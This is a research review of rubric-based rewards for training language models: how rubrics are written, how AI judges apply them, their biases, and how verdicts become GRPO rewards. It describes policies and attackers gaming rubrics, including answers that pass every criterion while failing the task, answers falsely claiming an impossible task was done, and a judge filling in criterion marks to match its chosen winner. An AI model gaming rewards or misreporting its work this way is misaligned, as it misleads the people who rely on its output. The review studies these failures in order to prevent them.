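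Results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, suggest that the lead is narrow in scope. The team trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B on science prompts, and it scored 58.5, against 85.7 for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.8 on GPQA but 49.3 on HealthBench. One AI-judged benchmark can show that training improved what the benchmark rewards, but showing that one model is better than another requires other tests and, in medicine, doctors to read the answers.

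### How model-written rubrics compare with experts' rubrics

The comparison most favourable to model-written rubrics is in *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026). Its system writes one rubric for each type of agent task, such as using a website or calling a series of software tools. Five experts rated the rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5. The model-written rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for lack of overlap and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6, 4.4 and 4.5 for expert-written ones. A generic list of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored only 1.6 for completeness. The model sometimes missed specialised obstacles, such as the puzzles websites use to block bots.

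Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote for 300 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics, using a smaller model to score how closely the criteria matched. When Qwen was given only the prompt, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no reasonably close match in its rubrics, and 56% of its own criteria had none in the physicians'. Giving Qwen retrieved rubrics cut both figures to about 41%, but also made its rubrics more repetitive.

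The researchers also asked whether the two kinds of rubric gave similar scores. They graded one physician-written answer per conversation with each rubric and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 0.55 with retrieval. A version of Qwen trained to imitate physicians' rubrics matched their wording more closely but reached only 0.46, so similar wording is a poor guide to whether two rubrics will give similar scores.

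Tkachenko and colleagues report a lower correlation, 0.39 on HealthBench and 0.43 on average across four benchmarks, even though their writer model, GPT-5.1, is much stronger. Their task was harder and closer to what training needs, because the rubrics had to rank eight answers to the same question, all from different models and several of them very strong.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap with *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers chosen for their difficulty. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference.

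| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Each judge used the same procedure with both rubrics, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it wrote, but two human criteria per prompt raised it to 75.4%.

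One prompt asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that invents a rate of 3% and penalises the one that asks. Another prompt asks for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The model-written rubric rewards an answer that falsely claims to have done it.

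These cases help explain why the studies disagree. An expert might well call the savings rubric relevant and reasonably complete, because correct arithmetic matters. But the rubric leads to the wrong verdict because it lacks the one criterion that decides this case. Ding measured how good rubrics look to experts, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether rubrics work on cases where a plausible one is most likely to fail. Ding's setting was also easier, since each rubric covered a whole type of task.

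The comparisons with physicians' rubrics may be too harsh, because they count a sensible criterion as an error if the physicians didn't write it. Physicians' rubrics are also imperfect. The physicians' own answers averaged only 0.37 when graded with them, and two physicians would not write identical rubrics, so a correlation of 1 is not a realistic target.

For anyone building a training set, RubricBench's result is the most important, because a trained policy will run into the cases where the rubric fails. It suggests using experts' time to add the few criteria that decide a case. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and say this still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

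### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric before a policy can learn to exploit them. In their system, RubricArmor, one model attacks the rubric by writing an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task. In one example, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

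An attack counts only if the judge gives the answer full marks and another model, which isn't given the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The system repeats this process for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

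Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The judge picked the better answer 70.1% of the time with first-draft rubrics and 77.1% with repaired ones. Repair added few criteria, raising the average on JudgeBench from 4.4 to 4.7. Accuracy gained much less when the attacker didn't write out deliberately bad answers. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

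Rubricon includes a similar search, with consistent results. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how well their rubrics matched experts' rankings after each step. The correlation stayed almost unchanged, at 0.36, after they chose the best of five drafts, borrowed criteria from the others and checked the prompt for missed requirements. It rose to 0.395 after two steps in which models wrote trial answers and looked for faults in them, and deleting bad criteria raised it to 0.41.

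The improvement in trained models is smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 prompts and tested them on a difficult part of HealthBench. Qwen3-4B scored 35.3 before training, 36.0 after training with first-draft rubrics and 37.9 after training with repaired ones. Repairs also help less when a strong model writes the rubrics. GLM-5.1's rubrics improved by less than one point on JudgeBench.

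The same model plays the attacker, the repairer and the two checkers, so a fault it can't recognise will probably survive. Independent test results can vary with the checker's setup. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) presents 169 tasks that can't be completed as asked and checks whether generated rubrics reward answers that pretend otherwise. For one writer model, the researchers kept the rubrics, the answers and the judge's scores fixed and changed only the setup of the final checker. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. A figure for how well a rubric resists gaming therefore means little unless the developer reports how the checking was done. An attacker also can't anticipate everything a policy will write, which is one reason some developers revise rubrics during training too.

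### A weak rubric, rewritten

Dhole and Agichtein print a rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone. The user in the prompt is in labour at a small rural health post with no advanced equipment or surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. Five of the rubric's ten criteria award a total of 17 points. The other five deduct a total of 17 points, even though they describe good behaviour, such as not advising the user to manage complications at home.

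A judge that applies this rubric literally will take points away from careful answers. An answer that meets all ten criteria gets 0, while one that meets the first five and also gives all the dangerous advice gets full marks. Reversed signs like these probably help explain why the physicians' own answers averaged −0.04 on rubrics written this way.

The table paraphrases the draft and gives a possible replacement for each criterion. Most of the new medical content comes from the physicians' rubric for the same question.

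| Draft criterion | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends transfer to a hospital if complications arise (+5) | Tells the user to have the staff at the post arrange transfer as soon as a complication starts (+10) | Almost any answer will mention a hospital. The staff are the people who can arrange the transfer. |
| Lists warning signs, such as heavy bleeding (+4) | Three criteria worth +3 each: names heavy bleeding; names severe pain that doesn't ease between contractions; names a long labour without progress | The draft doesn't say how many signs are enough. |
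| Gives clear steps for arranging transport (+3), and explains how to contact emergency services (+3) | Names another way to travel if there is no ambulance (+5) | The two drafts can reward the same sentence, and "clear" is a matter of opinion. |
| Avoids suggesting home management without professional care (−5) | Tells the user to carry out a manoeuvre she can't do on herself, such as turning the baby's shoulders (−10) | The sign was reversed. The draft was also too broad, because the physicians reward some simple self-help. |
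| Does not downplay the urgency (−4) | Says that a delay in reaching hospital can be dangerous (+5) | The sign was reversed, and a judge can find a statement more reliably than it can assess a tone. |
| Avoids treatments that need equipment the post lacks (−3) | Recommends having an operation at the post itself (−5) | The sign was reversed, and the judge would have had to guess what equipment the post has. |
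| Acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate (+2) | Deleted | Nearly any cautious sentence would pass. |
| Does not recommend waiting more than one to two hours (−3) | Suggests waiting to see whether a complication passes before seeking transfer (−10) | The sign was reversed, and the draft would allow an hour's wait during heavy bleeding. |
| Avoids definite diagnoses (−2) | Deleted | The user reports no symptoms, so there is nothing to diagnose. |
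| None | Says to massage the womb if there is heavy bleeding after the birth (+5) | The draft had nothing on what to do while waiting for transfer. |

A careful answer can now earn all 34 points and lose none. A clinician should still check the criteria and weights before anyone trains on them.

The new rubric also has a gap that an attacker could find. An answer could meet every positive criterion, then suggest treating a fever by inhaling steam from boiled herbs, and still get full marks. The physicians' rubric deducts 10 points for that. Adding a criterion with the same penalty for recommending any unproven treatment, with herbal steam as an example, would fix this. If the criterion named only herbal steam, an answer could recommend some other useless remedy and lose no points.

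## Choosing the judge that applies the rubric

Even a well-repaired rubric gives a bad reward if the judge misapplies it. One of the new criteria for the woman in labour awards 5 points for naming another way to travel if there is no ambulance. A lenient judge might give the points to "make sure you can get to a hospital", while a strict one might refuse them to an answer that suggests a neighbour's truck but never mentions ambulances. The policy would learn something different from each judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) varied the judge while keeping the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the trained model.

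### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains the user's conversation, the answer to grade, one or more criteria, and instructions on how to read them. The prompt often leaves out the criteria's weights, because the judge only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. The judge writes a verdict, usually with a short explanation, in a fixed format that a program can read. Developers often turn off the randomness in the judge's writing so that the same answer gets the same verdict each time.

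Most of the text in each call is input, and a judge that checks twelve criteria in separate calls has to read the answer twelve times. Some providers charge less for text that a model has just processed. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used this discount by putting the shared material first in each prompt and the criteria last.

### False credit and false rejection

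Developers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts on the same answers. The reference verdicts can come from people, from a program if one can check the criterion, or from a reference judge (a stronger model or a panel of them). Suppose that, according to the reference, the answers meet 40 of 100 criteria. The table shows the verdicts of two hypothetical judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
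|---|---|---|
| Met, and the judge credits it | 38 | 28 |
| Met, but the judge refuses it (false rejection) | 2 | 12 |
| Not met, but the judge credits it (false credit) | 12 | 2 |
| Not met, and the judge refuses it | 48 | 58 |
| Agreement with the reference | 86% | 86% |
| False-credit rate | 12 of 60, 20% | 2 of 60, 3% |
| False-rejection rate | 2 of 40, 5% | 12 of 40, 30% |

Agreement hides the difference between the two judges. Many studies instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that guesses scores 50%, while Judge A scores 87.5% and Judge B 83.3%. Another common measure, F1, combines the share of credited criteria that are met with the share of met criteria that the judge credits. Judge A also scores higher on F1, 0.84 to 0.80.

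Judge B may still be the better choice for training. In a benchmark the answers are fixed, so Judge A's false credits raise the scores but don't change the ranking if every model benefits equally. In training, the policy keeps writing new answers, and false credits affect what it writes. Suppose one answer in fifty contains the phrase "give an appropriate dose" and Judge A accepts this as a specific dose. That answer scores higher than the ones that mention no dose, so training makes the phrase more common, and Judge A's false-credit rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. A false rejection slows learning and may push the policy towards wording that the judge prefers, but it doesn't reward a bad answer. For criteria that deduct points the danger is reversed, because the policy gains when the judge overlooks a fault.

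Limited experimental evidence suggests that rewarding wrong answers harms training more than failing to reward correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) describes training a small model with deliberate errors in its reward. With no errors, the model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4. It fell to 47.8 when 10% of the correct answers lost their reward and to 46.8 when 10% of the wrong answers gained one. However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tried many combinations of the two error rates on programming tasks and found that neither kind of error was generally worse. Wrongly rewarding 30% of bad programs gave about the same results as wrongly failing 30% of good ones.

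Both experiments used random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit. Consistent errors are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a reward that accepted wrong numbers close to the right one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the trained models ended up worse. A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a good trained model.

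AI judges also tend to credit unmet criteria at a higher rate than they reject met ones, which is the riskier error. According to the research synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a weak judge falsely credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and falsely rejected 6.8% and 4.4% of met ones, respectively. Rule-based checkers tend to make the opposite error.

### How accurate judges are on single criteria

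Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 verdicts. About two thirds were on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and the rest were on records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the judges.

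| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, open weights | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small, open weights | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, small, open weights | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the annotators on this test. A small judge can be nearly as good as the best ones at grading reports but much worse at grading long agent records, so a developer needs to see how a judge performs on the kind of task the policy will do. The test is somewhat easier than real use because the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

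The leading models made two main kinds of mistakes when judging. Some gave credit for partial success, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, the criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to print a secret key but quoted the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed it because the refusal was correct, even though quoting the rule revealed part of the instructions.

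*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether answers followed instructions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, barely better than guessing. On the hard part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and o3 scored 84.8%.

The researchers had four models grade complete rubrics and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. Criteria that now got a unanimous verdict became the easy part, and the hard part came from the rest. A judge that scores 56% on the hard part could therefore still be right about most criteria in an ordinary rubric. The labels used as correct answers for the hard part came from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which probably inflates o3's score. People who checked 160 items from the whole set agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

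The results by type of criterion are more useful for writing rubrics. GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time when judging whether items appeared in the required order, and a program could often check the order instead.

### Setting up the call

The number of criteria the judge handles at once has the largest measured effect of any set-up choice. Pan and colleagues compared four arrangements on a sample of their data, again using balanced accuracy.

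| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole rubric in one call, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Long rubrics probably cause the judge to skip items or run them together. Scoring items in separate calls costs more because the judge rereads the answer each time, and written reasons add output that developers also pay for. How much accuracy is lost by grouping criteria in one call depends on the material. Peng and colleagues found small, mixed effects on research reports, but on coding records every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. For records of that length, one criterion per call is the safer default.

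The wording of the instructions also matters, and its effect depends on the judge. An instruction to demand explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points on the coding records and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one judge needs a new test before it is used with another. If a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, taking the majority of three to five verdicts helps, but more votes don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

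A judge can mark each criterion as met or not met, or give it a graded score. Both formats cost about the same per call, but judges agree with people more often on yes-or-no verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports agreement about 20 points higher with two grades than with three, though some of that gap arises because a third grade creates more ways to disagree. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched the human grade exactly on 44% of graded criteria and came within one step on 87%. It tended to avoid the middle of the scale. The order of the text in the prompt can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

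Yes-or-no verdicts typically err by losing information, as when a bare mention of fluids earned full points in the haemophilia rubric. For this reason, Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends three grades, worth 0, 0.5 and 1, although his mathematical model of the judge's scores failed on HealthBench. Another option is to split a graded criterion into several yes-or-no ones, which improved agreement between graders in work described in the survey by Chen and colleagues. It seems best to try splitting first when the parts are easy to name, and to use three grades for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity.

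**Reference answers.** Giving the judge a reference answer adds text to every call, and someone has to check that the answer is correct. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), reference answers raised the accuracy of three judges by 2.7 to 4.7 points, but misleading extra material lowered it. A judge may also reject a good solution because it differs from the reference. Putting only the necessary fact into the criterion reduces this risk.

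Developers should keep other graders' opinions out of the judge's prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with access to a database that confirmed an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. The judge still gave the agent a failing grade after reading a false note from an earlier "expert" check.

The writer of a criterion can test it with the chosen judge before using it. In the procedure from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, the writer grades an answer by hand and compares that grade with the judge's verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as a repeated stressed consonant at the start of words.

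### Verdicts that carry no doubt

A judge that returns only "met" or "not met" gives an uncertain verdict the same weight as a confident one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the RubricEval team) gives the example of an anxious user who asks for help with an interview. A warm reply meets three of five criteria and a curt one meets four. The curt reply wins because of one doubtful verdict, in which the judge wrongly credits it with an empathetic tone.

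Their remedy is to ask the judge the same thing in different words:

1. The judge marks each criterion six times, under six instructions with the same meaning, and the majority becomes the verdict.
2. The researchers measure how far the average of the six marks lies from that verdict. Six identical marks give a distance of 0, and four "met" out of six give 0.33.
3. They had already run the judge on about 2,000 criteria with known verdicts and recorded how far its average lay from the truth on each.
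4. The weight of the new verdict is (1 + n)/(N + 1), where N is the number of recorded distances and n is how many of them are at least as large as the new one.

If 300 of 2,000 recorded distances were 0.33 or more, the four-out-of-six verdict would get a weight of 301/2001, or 0.15, while a unanimous one would get 1. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The method guarantees at most a 10% chance that a verdict is both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less, provided that the new criteria resemble the recorded ones. A policy's answers change during training, which makes that condition harder to meet.

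The researchers tested three judges on five sets of answer pairs, and the weights improved accuracy every time. On RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 78.0% to 80.2% with human-written rubrics, but only from 50.1% to 51.5% with model-written ones, because weighting can't add a missing criterion. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 76.5% with the weights and 61.9% without. That difference is surprisingly large given the modest gain in accuracy, and it needs to be replicated. The method requires six calls per criterion, and a judge that makes the same mistake under all six wordings still gets full weight.

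Developers who train their own judge can make it worse at marking individual criteria if they reward only its final choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that writes criteria, marks them and then picks the better of two answers. When they rewarded only the final choice, its accuracy on that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had learned to pick a winner and fill in the marks to match. Supervising the criteria as well raised accuracy to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on the criteria.

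### Cheap judges and small judges

Training needs so many verdicts that the choice of judge often depends on price. At the prices Plesner and colleagues used, grading 1,000 HealthBench answers with Claude Opus 4.6, one criterion at a time, cost $133. Grading them with the open model Gemma 4 26B, with up to three criteria per call, cost $0.45. For a training run with 96,000 answers, the totals would be about $12,800 and $43. Most of the difference comes from the price per token.

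One study screened 52 judges, kept 12, and used them to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Three reference judges then scored the trained models. The 8B model trained with Gemma 4 26B as its judge scored, on average, within about one point of the best model for each task. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing these scores, so that figure is somewhat optimistic.

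A judge's agreement with the reference judges was only a rough guide to how well the trained policy would perform. GPT-oss-20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, against 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. One reason may be that training compares answers to the same prompt, so a mistake that affects all eight answers equally makes no difference, while F1 counts every mistake. F1 also ignores the weights of the criteria. Agreement is still useful for ruling out very weak judges. The study didn't test whether the policies had learned to exploit their judges, and it didn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

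Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an even smaller judge. They gave a small Qwen3 model a prompt, an answer and one criterion. Without changing the model, they took its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, at the last token. They then trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these activations whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion met. The probe outputs a probability rather than text.

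They trained the same 4B policy on the same science prompts with the same settings and changed only the judge. GPT-4o scored every finished policy. The middle column gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, measured by F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria. They fitted the probes separately for that test, on more labels.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score after training |
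|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 |
| Probe on a 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on a 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on a 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on an 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. Using the probe shortened the whole run by only about a fifth, because the policy still had to write its answers and learn from them. Labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

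The more accurate probes on larger models trained worse policies. The researchers suggest that these probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, leaving little difference between them to train on. This is a good reason to check the spread of a judge's scores as well as their accuracy.

The probe's lead over the 8B judge may come partly from learning GPT-4o's preferences, because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o also graded the final test. The 8B judge had no such training. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 of 100 questions, but they were comparing it with the untrained policy. The probe also needs new labels when the subject changes. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.72 on medical criteria, compared with 0.78 for one trained on medicine.

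### What AI judges tend to favour

Judges can be biased towards longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with people across several languages. When people called two answers equal and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured length far more than people did, while two smaller models favoured it slightly less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the bias towards answers with harmless padding fell from 0.55 for a 1.7B judge to about 0.13 for the strongest judges, so a better judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

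Judges can favor answers written in a confident tone. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested models as graders of job interviews, using a hedged and a confident version of the same technical content. Llama 70B found at least basic competence in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. The sample is small, but the effect matters in medicine, where a good answer often has to admit doubt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that more assertive wording changed judges' verdicts under an ordinary prompt but hardly at all under one of the alternative prompts.

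Research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting and fake references sway both AI and human judges. Criteria that reward citations are especially vulnerable to fake references.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how much judges favour their own answers on single criteria. It divided how often a judge wrongly gave credit to its own answers by how often it did so for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The first tests used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. On the code tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but this is based on few mistakes because 97% of its verdicts were right. On HealthBench, its ratio was 1.54, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.93 and Llama 4 Maverick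 0.71. Favouritism was stronger on criteria that deduct points, and stronger on communication and emergency referral than on accuracy.

Most of the evidence on how length and tone affect judges comes from judges that compare two answers or give an overall mark. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that awarding points against defined criteria is different. That is plausible for length, because padding earns no points on a criterion the answer plainly fails. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges can still favour their own answers when they score against defined criteria.

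### A judge from another model family

Using a judge and a policy from different developers removes the most direct form of self-preference. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps much less. It removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had judges rank answers to medical questions. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own answers, so using a larger judge from the policy's family probably won't help.

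Model families aren't fully separate, because developers often train models on text from other companies' models. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree. Panels of judges from several families reduce the bias further but don't remove it.

A judge from outside the family can still favor long, confident answers. Whether it makes different mistakes depends on the judges and on which mistakes are counted. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. But in a comparison described in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of another judge's most confident errors. A second judge is therefore most likely to catch mistakes in borderline cases, and a low-priced one may well miss the first judge's most confident errors.

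## Turning the judge's verdicts into a training reward

A judge that grades an answer against a rubric returns a list of verdicts, but training requires a single number. How developers combine the verdicts determines how much one wrong verdict changes the reward, and whether several minor merits can make up for a serious omission.

### The weighted formula

The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

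r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not.

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the amount owed, 3 for setting a date for payment and 2 for giving the address of the flat. It also has a negative criterion of weight 4 for insulting the landlord. To use the formula, the developers reword this criterion as "does not insult the landlord", and a letter that meets it earns the 4 points. The total weight is therefore 14.

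A polite letter that states the amount and the address but sets no date earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. If the judge accepts "please pay soon" as a date, the letter earns all 14 points and a reward of 1, the same as a letter with no faults.

HealthBench and many training set-ups instead subtract points for faults and divide by the positive weights only. The same letter then gets 7/10, or 0.7, and an insult would lower it to 0.3. A blank page gets 0, whereas under the first formula it gets 4/14, or 0.29, because it contains no insult. Each formula is a rescaled version of the other, so they rank the answers to one prompt in the same order. The order can differ if developers raise negative totals to 0, as the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. An insult with no other content then scores the same as a blank page, so training doesn't favor the blank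 page.

Tailoring the weights to each task may not be worth much effort. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, compared weights that the judge wrote for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on the three models tested, with almost no change in usefulness.

### How GRPO uses the rewards

Most of the experiments with rubrics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model on maths problems. It works like this:

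1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in Shao and colleagues' experiments, and each answer gets a reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
3. Training makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more probable and those of an answer with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
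4. Two limits keep the policy from changing too fast: a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. Lambert notes that GRPO runs often use far more answers per prompt because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

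Suppose the policy writes four letters to the landlord. Their rewards average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The last column shows the advantages if the judge wrongly gives letter A credit for including a date.

| Letter | Content | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after the false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amount and address, polite | 0.79 | +0.38 | +0.93 |
| B | Amount, date and address, polite | 1.00 | +1.30 | +0.93 |
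| C | Amount only, polite | 0.64 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| D | Date and address, with an insult | 0.36 | −1.45 | −1.46 |

The false credit more than doubles the push towards letter A. It also weakens the push towards letter B, the only polite letter with a real date, and makes C look worse although C itself has not changed. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so "please pay soon" becomes more probable along with the rest of letter A.

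A main practical argument for rubrics is that partial credit gives the answers in a group different rewards, and the policy can learn from those differences. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks that require many calls to tools such as calendars and databases. More than 85% of attempts failed, and a pass-or-fail reward would have given all of those 0. Their reward was instead the share of essential criteria met, so an attempt that met three of five earned 0.6. After training, the share of tasks passed on a separate test, at the stricter of two thresholds, rose from 7.7% to 17.3%.

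Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward when the judge gives partial credit. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compare a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so a difference that may be only noise in the judge's marks affects the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Weng and colleagues subtract the average but multiply by a fixed number instead of dividing. In a trial run with only one policy, this version improved faster and reached a higher peak.

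### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

When the reward is the sum of the scores on each criterion, an answer can make up for failing one hard criterion by meeting a few easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how easily this happens, before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

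Some criteria also make sense only if another one is met. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that gets credit for using evidence even though its facts are wrong. The judge may be right that the answer uses evidence, but the answer doesn't deserve the points.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either if the judge gives continuous scores. One common score compares the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the verdict on a criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average score for answers that meet a criterion and for answers that don't. The gap averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria on which the judge is confident count for much more than those on which it is uncertain.

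Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made the rewards worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. The share of groups that the reward put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap also enlarges the noise in that criterion. Capping how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers worked better. Plain met-or-not verdicts ordered only 31.4% of groups correctly because they produce many ties, while using the judge's probability of "Yes" as the score ordered 74.6% correctly. Developers who can read those probabilities can therefore get a much finer reward from the same judge at no extra cost.

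### One overall score from a judge that has read the rubric

A developer can give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up verdicts. This takes one call per answer and no numerical weights. However, nobody can see how each criterion affected the rating, and Pan and colleagues found that judges make more mistakes on individual criteria when they handle a whole rubric at once.

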